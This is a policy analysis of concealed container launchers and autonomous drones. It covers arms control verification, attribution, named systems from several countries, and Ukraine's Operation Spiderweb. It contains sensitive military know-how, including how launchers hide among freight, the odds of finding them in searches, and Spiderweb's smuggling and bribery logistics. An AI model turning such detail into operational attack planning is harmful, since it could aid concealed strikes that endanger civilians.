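# Concealed commercial launch platforms for autonomous munitions: arms control verification, attribution and threat models

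## What concealed launchers, autonomous munitions and verification are

A concealed commercial launch platform is a truck, shipping container, merchant ship or building that looks civilian and holds weapons ready to launch. Several states have built missile launchers that fit inside a standard freight container. In June 2025, Ukraine struck air bases deep inside Russia with drones that trucks had carried close to the bases. Many drones now run software that does part of the operator's work, and a few can probably pick their own targets. Anyone trying to limit these weapons or identify who used one therefore has to look for both the launcher and the software.

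Concealed launchers raise different questions for arms control inspectors, investigators and security planners. An inspector looking at a container on a truck, under an agreement that limits such weapons, needs to know whether it holds a launcher of the limited type, whether its owner has declared it, and whether the munitions inside could choose targets without an operator. An investigator arrives after the launch, when the container may be empty or burnt out, and needs to know who loaded it, who gave the order and whether a person chose the targets. A security planner has no specific container to examine and needs to estimate how many there could be, what they could reach and how much warning a defender would get. The inspector can ask the owner to open the container, but the investigator and the planner have to work without the owner's help.

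### Container launchers, disguise and weapons placed in advance

A container launcher is a missile or drone launcher built into a standard-size shipping container. An army may use one simply because containers travel easily by road, rail and sea, without intending to deceive anyone. Kyiv Post reported that images of a US Army missile launcher rising out of a standard container appeared during President Trump's visit to Fort Bragg, an army base, in June 2025. Asia Times describes an American system of this type, called PFAL, which fires artillery rockets and short-range ballistic missiles from two pods. A container launcher standing on a military base with soldiers around it is not a concealed commercial launch platform.

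Such a container becomes a disguise when its owner sends it out among civilian traffic and relies on it looking like the rest. The Washington Times (2025) names two cruise missiles designed for this, Russia's Club-K and China's YJ-18C, which fire from what appears to be an ordinary freight container. Its account of the Chinese missile relies on US officials and intelligence reports from 2019 about flight tests and planned deployment, which are much stronger evidence of what the design allows than of what the Chinese navy has done with it. According to Asia Times, PFAL could also be hidden on a truck, railcar or ship. Disguise therefore depends on how the owner uses a launcher, and an inspector who examines only the hardware will not detect it.

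Placing weapons near the target in advance is different from disguising them. The leading case is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack, in which trucks carried small quadcopters close to their targets. Because the quadcopters needed only a short range, a treaty that counted only long-range missiles would have missed all of them. Weapons that wait near a target usually need a disguise too, so people often confuse the two ideas. However, a disguised launcher can be far from its target. The Washington Times describes how a freighter carrying Club-K missiles could threaten American cities from 1,000 miles offshore. Planners would need radar coverage and interceptors to defend against that ship, but they would have to watch the roads outside a base to stop a truck.

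### One-way attack drones

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on the target. If it can wait or search before it strikes, it is also a loitering munition. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* treats loitering munitions as a subset of one-way attack drones, because some one-way attack drones cannot loiter.

Sources classify the same weapon differently, which affects what an arms control limit would cover. RUSI's *Clear Warning*, a commentary on the 2026 Iran war from a London defence institute, reserves "drone" for aircraft meant to return and calls Iran's Shahed-136 a loitering munition. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones* argues that the Shahed is a missile, because NATO's glossary counts any self-propelled munition with a controlled course as one. A limit on "missiles" would therefore cover the Shahed under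 NATO's definition. If the limit applied only to "cruise missiles", there would be disputes over every upgrade because, as Missile Matters notes, Russia has given some of its long-range drones turbojet engines, homing sensors and heavier payloads, and each change brings them closer to a cheap cruise missile.

The Iran war also showed how hard these weapons are to find before launch. Israel and the United States began their attack on 28 February 2026, and Iran kept firing salvoes of loitering munitions for 53 days, until 22 April, despite great efforts to stop them. RUSI attributes this partly to mobile launch, which makes the weapons hard to hunt, and adds that outsiders struggled to estimate how many Iran had left. Mobility alone caused these difficulties, without the launchers being disguised as freight.

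### What the software does and what people still do

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. In September 2026, the states that discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, adopted a characterization of them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that it is based on what a system can do. Most drones in use today are not this autonomous. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that AI in Ukrainian drones took over individual tasks, which people can hand over while keeping others, but did not usually handle the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target.

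Navigation is the least contentious autonomous function. Software keeps the drone on its route, often without satellite positioning, which jammers can block. A person still chooses the destination, views the camera footage from there and decides whether to strike.

Terminal guidance steers the weapon through the last part of its flight, often to a target that a human has chosen. In the Ukrainian version described by Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on an object in the video picture, and the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming then cuts the link. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the AI flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and quotes an estimate that one or two such drones per target can often do what otherwise takes eight or nine. Terminal guidance can also mislead investigators, because a drone that had no radio contact when it hit may still have been carrying out its pilot's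 earlier choice. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds.

In autonomous target selection, software decides which object to hit. This capability predates the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy could find and attack radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s. The strongest recent candidate is Russia's V2U drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but enough computing power to run recognition and decision software. In combat, the drones flew through jammed areas and appeared to choose targets on their own.

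Bondar says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That caution is justified because the evidence consists of missing parts and behaviour that observers saw from outside. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote later in 2026, is less clear. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single drone, with Russia the closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" includes planning a route and working out how to reach a general goal. An autonomous weapon, by definition, only has to select and hit a target, which requires less autonomy.

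People still decide whether to launch a weapon that selects its own targets, when to launch it, into what area, and against what sort of object. It can be hard to tell when selection passes from the person to the software. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search out the vehicles one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets, and the Pentagon's definitions do not settle the question.

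Coordination means making many drones act together. A single strike by one small piloted drone currently takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. At that rate, launching fifty drones at once would take 150 to 300 people, or somewhat fewer if crews shared engineers and commanders. Software can reduce that number by letting drones coordinate among themselves, as V2Us seem to do by recognising visual markings on one another, or by directing them all from the ground. Ukraine's Delta system already merges sensor data and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. CSIS expects such programs to choose targets eventually, and wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover them when they do. Coordination alone does not make a weapon autonomous,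 because the software may only be assigning drones to targets that a person has approved.

A drone may be able to do more on its own than its owner allows. The Pentagon distinguishes between semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, operator-supervised weapons, which act alone while a person watches and can step in, and autonomous weapons. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as operator-supervised, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator has to approve each engagement, which makes the drone semi-autonomous. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a system act alone is part of what makes it autonomous.

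### How verification works

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. Podvig (2022), in *Exploring Options for Missile Verification*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes it from monitoring, which tries to build a picture of everything relevant that a state is doing. Verification checks only particular promises, so the parties first define the limited item, for example a freight container fitted with equipment to launch guided munitions. Each party then makes a declaration, a formal statement of how many it has and where they are.

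The other parties compare the declaration with what their own satellites and remote sensors detect. Diplomats call these national technical means, and states can use them whether or not the agreement mentions them. Inspectors visit sites, count what is there and check it against the declaration. Their work is far easier when a limited item has an observable difference, a visible feature that distinguishes it from similar items that are not limited. Many agreements also require notice when items move. Past limits on mobile missiles worked because these sources of information overlapped, so a false entry in one was likely to contradict another.

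Whether an agreement is effectively verifiable is a judgement, and Podvig acknowledges that it is partly political. The usual standard is that the parties can detect a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement allows each side 100 container launchers, and that 30 more would make a military difference. A secret workshop building five a month would produce those 30 in six months. If the other side needs three months to respond, it has to discover the workshop within the first three. With one round of checks a month, and a 20 per cent chance that any round finds the workshop, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The chance over the full six months is about 74 per cent, but that includes discoveries made too late for the other side to respond. The parties would still have to judge whether a 49 per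 cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

Podvig thinks this view of verification leaves out its main use, letting honest states prove that they are honest. Outright violations are very rare, and in most disputes the strongest evidence against a state has been its reluctance to cooperate with the checks. This is a fair reading of agreements between states that chose to sign them, but it is less reassuring for concealed launchers, because an armed group or a state outside the agreement declares nothing and has no inspections to refuse.

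### The freight problem and the software problem

Disguising a launcher as freight lowers the chance that a round of checks finds the violation, which was 20 per cent in the example. If neither a satellite nor a roadside inspector can tell the launcher from the ordinary containers around it, that chance might drop to 1 per cent, and the chance of finding the violation in time to about 3 per cent. More frequent checks would help only a little. To do much better, the parties need a way to distinguish the launcher from freight, or a reason to open one container rather than another.

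Opening a container does not show whether the munitions inside are autonomous. The same armed drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that the only difference is in the control software. Armed forces would think it far too intrusive to let outsiders read that software. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could load a different version soon afterwards. The cheat in the example, who needed six months, would now need only the time an upload takes, and no inspection schedule can keep up with that. American rules already treat software as something that can change a weapon's status, although the Pentagon can read its own code and a foreign inspector cannot. The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for senior review when a modification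 makes an existing weapon autonomous, and for a fresh review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially.

A drone's hardware can sometimes rule out human control in flight. The V2U, for example, appears to have no radio or other link, and a drone without one cannot receive orders after launch. A working radio, however, proves only that an operator could have taken part. Altmann wrote in 2024 that weapons able to search an area and choose their own targets did not yet exist. The V2U probably makes that statement out of date, but his argument about software does not depend on it.

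## Missile and drone launchers built into shipping containers

### Club-K

Russia's Club-K was the first container launcher to attract wide attention. *Russian Firm Denies 'Club-K' Missiles Could Be Used By Terrorists* (Synovitz, 2010) reports that Concern Morinformsystem-Agat, a state-controlled firm in Moscow, was promoting it online and at arms fairs by April 2010. A Reuters report from that year, reprinted in the shipping journal AJOT, described four cruise missiles in a standard 40-foot container. The defence analyst Robert Hewson told Reuters that a system would cost $10–20 million and warned that it could end up in the wrong hands unless Russia controlled sales tightly.

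Accounts differ on how Club-K fires. In the promotional video that Reuters described, the container's roof lifts off and the missiles stand upright. According to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2012), the launcher and missile have to slide out of the container before firing, which limits where it can be placed on a container ship. StrategyPage also mentions a version with a smaller missile that has a range of 130 kilometres and a 145-kilogram warhead.

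The firm said it tested Club-K with Kh-35UE anti-ship missiles in August 2012 (Army Recognition, *company Concern Morinformsystem-Agat conducts test of its Club-K container Missile System*). Six years later, Nye knew of no confirmed sales (*A Russian company is selling shipping containers packed with cruise missiles*, 2018). The public evidence for Club-K therefore consists mainly of a video, exhibits at arms shows and the maker's account of a test.

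### Iranian and Chinese launchers on cargo ships

On 13 February 2024, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps announced its first launch of ballistic missiles from a ship. Its video shows two missiles rising from containers on the deck of the *Shahid Mahdavi*, a former container ship, and then launching. Binnie (2024) identifies them as Fateh-family missiles. RUSI's *Iran's Modern Q-Ship* dates the test to January.

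The range of these missiles is uncertain. RUSI thinks they were most likely Fateh-110s, which reach 200 to 500 kilometres, but The Maritime Executive's *Iran Launches Ballistic Missile From the Deck of a Container Ship* identifies the missile as the Dezful. AFP's *Iran fires first ship-based long-range ballistic missiles* (2024) gives a range of 1,700 kilometres. Because area grows with the square of distance, a defender using AFP's figure has to watch more than eleven times as much sea as one using RUSI's upper estimate.

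China's container weapons are harder to assess. Evidence since the 2019 reports on the YJ-18C comes from photographs and video. In late December 2025, photographs from a Shanghai shipyard showed the cargo vessel *Zhong Da 79* carrying vertical missile launchers, radar and self-defence systems in modified freight containers, according to *Could China's containerised aircraft launcher reshape rules of modern warfare?* (Liu, 2026). The photographs do not show whether the launchers held missiles or could fire them.

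The same ship carried an electromagnetic catapult for aircraft. At the end of June 2026 the catapult's developer, the Beijing Institute of Technology, posted a video of it, although the post later seems to have disappeared. In the video, three eight-wheeled trucks line up on what looks like a runway and lock together, and a propeller drone accelerates along them and takes off. The video also shows the catapult modules being loaded onto the *Zhong Da 79*, but the drone was launched on land.

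### American launchers

The US Navy's Mk 70 is the most mature American design. It fires Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 missiles from a ship's deck or a tractor-trailer, and the Navy was already fielding it in 2025, according to *Mysterious Shipping Container Rocket Launcher Spotted At Trump’s Visit To Fort Bragg* (Trevithick, 2025). *Navy test-fires missile from mobile launcher aboard LCS Savannah* (Ziezulewicz, 2023) reports that the Navy fired a missile from a containerized launcher aboard the USS *Savannah* in October 2023. *U.S. Navy deploys containerizes launching system* (DVIDS, 2026), a photo release from the Pentagon's media service, shows sailors loading a containerized launcher onto a C-17 transport aircraft for a Norwegian-led exercise in the far north.

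PFAL, the launcher at Fort Bragg, is a US Special Operations Command prototype. TWZ's *Mysterious Guided Rocket Launcher Disguised In A Shipping Container At Fort Bragg* (2025) reports that an Army spokesperson confirmed this and said the Army had not fielded it. Its two pods hold twelve artillery rockets or two ATACMS ballistic missiles. Current rockets reach about 80 kilometres, a newer type 150, and ATACMS 300. Trevithick's first report had suggested that PFAL could also fire the 500-kilometre Precision Strike Missile. The spokesperson ruled that out, although older budget documents show that the Army planned to add the missile eventually.

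GRIZZLY, from the American company Lockheed Martin, is much smaller. It fits a four-rail helicopter launcher for Hellfire missiles into a 10-foot container. *Hellfire Missile Launcher Tucked Inside A Container Rolled Out By Lockheed* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 Lockheed announced two live-fire tests, one with a vertical launch and one with an angled launch. *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground tests containerized missile launcher* (Schauer, 2026) describes a later demonstration against a drone, using another missile, JAGM. GRIZZLY is mainly an air-defence weapon, so a treaty limit on all container launchers would cover defensive systems too. In August, Lockheed also announced the first firing of a container launcher for guided artillery rockets (*Lockheed Martin Tests New Containerized GMLRS Launcher*, Aviation Week, 2026).

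The Pentagon wants containers that can recover drones as well as launch them. In February 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for a container that could lie dormant, launch drones on command, recover them and prepare them to fly again, with a crew of no more than two. *Hunt For Container Launchers Packed With Drones Kicked-Off By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the notice. In April, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research, asked for ideas for groups of up to 500 drones that a container would store, launch, recover and recharge over several days. *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that this is a request for ideas and that nobody knows whether it will produce a weapon.

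Threat estimates based on DARPA's figure of 500 drones need to account for weight. The largest drones within its limits weigh about 600 kilograms, so 500 of them would weigh 300 tonnes, roughly ten times the usual maximum for a loaded freight container. A group of 500 would have to consist mainly of small drones or fill several containers. Simpler drone containers already work. In August 2026, one labelled "Bee Hive" launched Bumblebee V2 drones one after another at Fort Bragg, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

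### German, Norwegian and South Korean launchers

The German company Rheinmetall has shown two drone containers. The first, developed with Israel's UVision and presented in 2024, has 126 launch cells for Hero loitering munitions, according to DroneXL (2026). The second, a mock-up unveiled near Paris in June 2026, holds 18 of Rheinmetall's FV-014 loitering munitions in a 20-foot container. *Rheinmetall pitches shipping container that can spit out swarms of attack drones* (Sprenger, 2026) gives the FV-014 a range of 100 kilometres, a flight time of 70 minutes and a 4-kilogram warhead. Rheinmetall had demonstrated the munition with its container launcher by August, according to *Rheinmetall develops ‘sleeper’ drone strike, a la Spider Web* (Singsit, 2026).

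Rheinmetall plans to publish the design of the slots and connectors so that other companies can make munitions that fit them. If other companies do, an inspector who recognises the container will not know from that alone what it fires or how far.

Norway's Kongsberg put four Naval Strike Missiles into a 20-foot container and fired a test round from it on 1 October 2026. A second firing, with the missile held in place, tested the blast's effect on the container. *Kongsberg demonstrates containerised 'NSM in a box'* (Scott, 2026) gives the missile's range as more than 250 kilometres, while *NSM Missile System Evolves with Container-Based Launcher* (Militarnyi, 2026) gives it as more than 185. Each missile has a 120-kilogram warhead, so the four carry 480 kilograms. Rheinmetall's 18 drones carry 72 kilograms, a difference that a count of containers or munitions would not show.

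South Korea's Hanwha fired a Chunmoo guided missile from a ship off Mississippi on 15 November 2026. The launcher stood on a pallet, although some accounts might lead an analyst to count the test as a container launch. Schuler (2026), in *Hanwha Test-Fires Palletized Missile Launcher from Ship Off Mississippi Coast*, reports that the company will use the test data to develop both pallet and container versions and has set no date for deployment.

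| System and country | Munition | Container | Published range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club-K, Russia | 4 cruise missiles | 40 ft | 130 km for the smaller missile | Marketed from 2010; maker reported a test in 2012 |
| YJ-18C, China | Cruise missile | Freight container | Not given | US officials reported flight tests in 2019 |
| *Zhong Da 79* modules, China | Unnamed missiles; drones from a catapult | Modified freight containers; catapult on trucks | Not given | On the ship in December 2025; drone launch on land in 2026 |
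| *Shahid Mahdavi* launchers, Iran | 2 Fateh-family ballistic missiles | Size not given | 200–500 km (RUSI); 1,700 km (AFP) | Fired at sea in early 2024 |
| Mk 70, United States | Tomahawk, SM-6 | Size not given | Not given | Fielding under way in 2025 |
| PFAL, United States | 12 rockets or 2 ATACMS | Size not given | 80–150 km; 300 km | Prototype |
| GRIZZLY, United States | Hellfire or JAGM | 10 ft | Not given | Tested in 2026 |
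| DARPA request, United States | Up to 500 drones | Standard military container or similar | Not given | Request for ideas |
| Hero launcher, Germany and Israel | 126 loitering munitions | Modified containers | Not given | Shown in 2024 |
| FV-014 launcher, Germany | 18 loitering munitions | 20 ft | 100 km | Mock-up, then demonstration, in 2026 |
| Naval Strike Missile module, Norway | 4 anti-ship missiles | 20 ft | Over 185 or over 250 km | Prototype; test round fired in October 2026 |
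| Chunmoo ship launcher, South Korea | Guided missile | None; pallet | Not given | Fired from a ship in November 2026 |

### Why armed forces want them

Container launchers let an armed force spread its weapons in small groups across distant bases, islands or ships, and the groups can still share targeting information. They are less obvious targets than a few large launchers, and they can launch from unexpected directions. RUSI argues that the *Shahid Mahdavi* forces Iran's opponents either to move air defences away from the directions they already guard or to buy more.

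Low cost is another attraction. A Lockheed manager told reporters that several cheap launchers can do the work of one large magazine, and the company says it built GRIZZLY in six months, largely from existing parts. According to *Hanwha tests Chunmoo missile off Mississippi coast* (Bahtic, 2026), Hanwha promises the US Navy its system at "a fraction of the cost of other systems". These are sales claims, and neither company has published a price that would allow a comparison.

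RUSI estimates that Iran's ship cost less than $20 million, and perhaps twice that with the military refit. The Arsenal Ship, an American design from the 1990s for a vessel full of missile silos, would have cost $500–800 million. These totals are not directly comparable, because the American ship would have carried a large number of missiles and Iran's video shows two. A fair comparison would need the cost per missile ready to fire, including the missiles themselves.

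Standard dimensions also let an army move a launcher without a special vehicle. Automated containers reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. At the crew sizes that CSIS counted, attacking with 500 drones at once would take 1,500 to 3,000 people, which is why the Pentagon wants containers that launch and recover drones automatically.

Finally, a launcher that resembles freight is difficult to target. General Ronald Clark, who commanded US Army forces in the Pacific, said in June 2025 that placing "boxes of rockets" that look like "boxes of something else" in many locations gives an adversary pause. Suppose a base has ten loaded launchers among 190 identical ordinary containers, and an attacker has 40 missiles, each able to destroy one container. If the attacker cannot tell which containers are launchers, the missiles will destroy two launchers on average. If the launchers were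 recognisable, the attacker could aim four missiles at each.

The same calculation gives an attacker a reason to strike ordinary containers. Asia Times reports legal and political concerns about putting such launchers on allied soil or civilian cargo ships. A crisis could also become more dangerous if each side suspects that the other's freight hides launchers.

### Disguise and standard dimensions

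Only some of these designs depend on looking like freight. Club-K's marketing showed the launcher hidden among other containers on a train or ship. PFAL looks like an ordinary container from outside, and GRIZZLY's makers openly count on an enemy being unsure which containers hold missiles. New Atlas' *Lockheed Martin plays "hide the missile" with shipping container launcher* presents this uncertainty as the main point of the design. GRIZZLY would still work as an air-defence launcher if an enemy knew its location, but it would be easier to destroy.

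The Mk 70 matches a shipping container more in size than in appearance. It closely resembles the Army's Typhon launcher, which has a container design but, as TWZ points out, does not look like an unmodified shipping container. An inspector could look for that difference. Hanwha's pallet launcher is not disguised as freight, and DARPA would consider suitcase-sized systems as long as existing military transport can carry them.

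Kongsberg's and Rheinmetall's containers could make launchers easier to install or help conceal them. Kongsberg mainly advertises easy installation on trucks, ships and land, but one of its executives also said customers could place the module in advance and deploy it "discreetly". Rheinmetall suggested lining up containers along a border, perhaps under camouflage. Finding a camouflaged container requires a different search from finding one disguised as freight, which sits in plain view among similar containers.

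Iran disguised the launchers but not the ship. TWZ's *Iran Fires Ballistic Missile From A Shipping Container At Sea* describes the launchers as looking like standard containers, but the ship was painted naval grey and had openly joined the Guard Corps' fleet in March 2023, so foreign navies had good reason to watch it. The same containers aboard a working merchant ship would be much harder to single out and would raise separate legal questions.

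### What a launcher needs besides the container

A container full of missiles cannot attack anything without targeting data. Club-K needs at least a second container for targeting, according to Nye, and a third can carry a drone to find targets and check the damage. This partly supports the maker's denial that terrorists could use it, since a stolen launch container would not be a complete system. Task & Purpose's *The Army’s latest anti-drone tool fires missiles from a cargo container* reports that GRIZZLY used outside radars and drone-tracking software in its test. Kongsberg's module relies on equipment elsewhere for mission planning. An observer can look for this supporting equipment, although a missile aimed at a fixed target, such as an airfield, needs no radar nearby at the moment of launch.

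A launcher also needs to receive orders, either from a crew on the spot or from a commander by radio or cable. Lockheed says operators can control GRIZZLY remotely and leave it "somewhat unattended", with support nearby. DARPA wants its containers to have their own communications, computing and energy storage. Kongsberg found room inside for a generator and electronics. Antennas, cables, heat and visits from maintenance crews could therefore reveal a launcher, but a dormant one may show few of these signs for long periods.

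Signs of a crew are easier to find on a ship. RUSI estimates that a merchant vessel of the *Shahid Mahdavi*'s size normally carries about 25 people, and that weapons officers and guards might raise that to as many as 50. Port officials could notice the increase if they saw an accurate crew list.

Above all, the munition needs a clear path out. The roofs of PFAL, GRIZZLY and Kongsberg's module open before firing, so no other container can sit on top. Kongsberg also has to consider the exhaust blast and the angle at which missiles leave a ship. PFAL's launcher cannot turn sideways inside its container, so the crew has to point the whole container roughly towards the target or place several containers facing different ways. China's catapult needs even more room because it uses three trucks in a straight line.

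These requirements help narrow a search without opening any containers. In the earlier example, suppose that 150 of the 190 ordinary containers have others stacked on top of them. The attacker can ignore those 150 and aim at the remaining 50, so the 40 missiles will destroy eight launchers on average instead of two. An inspector would also have fewer containers to check. This method works only if the containers are not moved, because a crane can uncover a launcher shortly before use.

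Automated drone equipment is a weaker sign. The Chinese company DAMODA introduced a container in 2025 that launches, recovers and recharges thousands of small quadcopters for light shows. An inspector who finds drones, chargers and an opening roof would still need to look for warheads, military communications or other evidence that the system is a weapon.

### How autonomous the munitions are

Of the munitions in these launchers, the Naval Strike Missile is the one most explicitly described as targeting autonomously. Scott calls it "highly autonomous". Near the end of its flight, the missile compares infrared images with a stored library of heat signatures, and its software identifies types of target and picks out the intended one, according to Militarnyi. The software chooses which vessel to hit if the crew has named a type of ship and an area of sea, rather than a particular ship for it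 to find again. The October firing did not test this targeting, because Kongsberg used a ballistic test vehicle to check the launch.

Rheinmetall describes a more limited role for the FV-014's software. The munition flies to coordinates supplied by a network of sensors and can circle until ground commanders call for a strike. By the company's account, people decide whether to attack, but it is unclear what the munition would do if it lost contact. GRIZZLY can fire laser-guided Hellfires, which follow a laser spot that someone puts on the target, or a version with its own radar seeker. PFAL's rockets and missiles are also guided, but a weapon that flies to coordinates entered by its crew does not select a target.

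In the Pentagon's two drone requests, "autonomous" mostly describes the container. DARPA wants software to handle launch, landing, storage, recharging, routes and collision avoidance, none of which involves choosing what to attack. DIU wants its system to work with an operator "in the loop", who approves a decision before the system acts, or "on the loop", who only supervises. Since the same container must support both, an inspector could not tell by examining it which form of control its owner would use in an attack.

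## Attacks launched from trucks and other civilian cover

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, small drones rose out of cargo trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers on the tarmac. Ukraine launched them from wooden cabins that ordinary trucks carried as freight, not from the factory-built launchers that arms companies advertise. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU or SSU) ran the operation, and its head, Vasyl Maliuk, led the preparations for more than a year and a half.

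CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives the fullest public account of the operation. Ukrainian operatives smuggled explosives, parts for the cabins and about 150 drones into Russia, and launched 117 of the drones. Nobody has fully explained what happened to the other 33 or so.

Most of the people involved did not know what they were working on. Maliuk told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that some built drones and others arranged transport without learning the purpose, and that his service bribed Russian customs officials to get some components past sanctions. According to Ukrinform's *SBU created logistics company in Chelyabinsk for Operation Spiderweb*, the service also set up its own freight business in Chelyabinsk, a Russian city near the Urals.

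The truck drivers were Russians who apparently thought they were hauling normal cargo. The SBU's plan depended on their arriving at set places at set times, and this nearly failed. Maliuk said in a later interview reported by RBC-Ukraine that he had wanted to strike before 9 May, but some of the drivers went drinking over Easter and the public holidays and his people could not reach them. This delayed the operation by about a month.

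The drones hit four bases spread across Russia. Dyagilevo, where Russia trains bomber crews and repairs their aircraft, is about 470 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and Ivanovo, the main station for A-50 radar planes, is about 700. Olenya is in the Arctic, some 1,900 kilometres north of Ukraine. Belaya is more than 4,000 kilometres away in Siberia, where Ukraine had never before struck a military target. Russia's defence ministry also mentioned an attack in the Amur region in the far east, so CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, counts five targeted bases, while the SBU lists four. CSIS found no confirmed damage in Amur.

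Operators opened the cabin roofs by remote control and the drones took off. They had so little distance to cover that the bases' air defences, designed for larger aircraft and missiles, did not react in time. India TV describes a clip that appears to show bystanders climbing onto one truck to stop the launch. The trucks blew up after the drones had left, and by then, according to CSIS, everyone who had knowingly taken part was out of Russia. That left the police with burnt vehicles and drivers who could say little about who had hired them. The disguise also raises the legal question of perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust in protected status in order to kill, injure or capture.

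### How many aircraft the drones destroyed

Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, and the SSU added that most were beyond repair. Independent counts are much lower. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025), published on the legal and security site Lawfare five days after the attack, gives a confirmed minimum of 13: eight Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-22 transport. CEPA's count of destroyed aircraft is almost the same, but lists seven Tu-95s and an An-12 instead of the An-22. The American estimate, reported in Reuters' *Russia says foiled Ukrainian attack on air bases deep inside Russia* (2026), is that the attack destroyed around ten.

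| Source | Destroyed or damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SSU | 41 | "Most" of the 41, so at least 21 |
| CEPA, from open sources | At least 22 | 12, preliminary |
| Weaver | At least 13 | Not separated |
| United States, via Reuters | Not given | Around 10 |

Part of the gap between Ukraine's figures and outside estimates comes from comparing aircraft hit with aircraft destroyed. Ukraine's claim of 41 aircraft hit is about four times the outside estimate of ten destroyed. When hits are compared with hits and losses with losses, Ukraine's figures are about double the outside estimates in both cases.

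The remaining difference probably reflects what each side could see. A burnt bomber leaves a wreck and a scorched patch that satellites can photograph for days. A small charge that punches a hole in a wing can ground an aircraft until it is repaired, but the damage may not be visible from above. The SBU had video from its own drones, in which an aircraft grows larger until the picture stops. This is good evidence that the drone hit the aircraft, but it shows little about the damage. The number of aircraft hit could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 41, while the number destroyed is probably close to the outside counts, because burnt-out bombers are difficult to hide.

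CSIS repeats the figure of more than 40 as fact but gives no separate count, so it does not independently confirm the figure. Both governments also had reasons to distort the numbers. In October 2025, Russia's special services claimed that foreign partners had supervised the operation and that it had done no significant harm. The SBU called this an excuse for the Russian services' own failure, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures* (2025). Even the American estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim of no significant harm. Russia stopped building Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s in 1993, as Weaver notes, so it cannot replace the ones it lost.

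Ukraine's best-known statistic is that the drones destroyed 34 per cent of the strategic cruise missile carriers "at the main Russian airfields", as quoted in Pohorilov (2025), *Ukraine's Security Service head sums up results of operation*. Later accounts gave the figure as 34 per cent of Russia's whole fleet. Weaver estimates that Russia had about 50 Tu-95s and 50 Tu-22M3s before the attack, so the 12 bombers in his count would be about 12 per cent of the two fleets combined. They would be 34 per cent only if the main airfields had held about 35 bombers between them. The SBU has not said how many it thinks were there, so outsiders cannot check the percentage.

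Even the lower figures are serious for a planner. If 117 drones destroyed 12 aircraft, Ukraine used about ten drones per aircraft. CSIS puts the price of one drone at $600 to $1,000, so the drones cost at most $10,000 per aircraft destroyed. That excludes the 18 months of work, the trucks, the bribes and the people, which must have cost far more than the drones.

### How autonomous Spiderweb was

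People chose the targets before the drones took off. In an interview reported by the Ukrainian agency UNN, Maliuk said the pilots entered the control room at five o'clock on the morning of the attack, handed over their phones, and each received a specific aircraft to attack, with a model of the terrain and a route to fly. CEPA reports that they worked from Ukraine and watched video from the drones over Russian commercial mobile networks, where their signals were hard to distinguish from civilian traffic.

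The SBU also said, in Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*'s paraphrase, that a drone that lost its signal switched to an autonomous mode and followed a planned route with the help of AI, and that its warhead activated automatically when it reached the designated target. This is compatible with Maliuk's account of the pilots, because terminal guidance could have kept a drone flying towards the aircraft its pilot was assigned. The words "designated target" suggest that the drone kept to that aircraft rather than choosing a bomber itself, but the SBU has not said how many drones lost their signal or what those drones then did.

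Outside analysts have found little to add. CEPA thinks machine vision may have helped in the last seconds of flight, since Ukraine already used such guidance on other short-range drones, but it says there is no direct evidence. Ukrainian planners reportedly studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and CSIS infers that pictures of these aircraft were used to train recognition software on the drones. However, a human pilot would need the same pictures to know where to aim, and the later footage of drones striking the marked spots fits either explanation. CSIS acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted strike, but it still lists AI-enabled targeting among the operation's lessons, which is more than its evidence supports.

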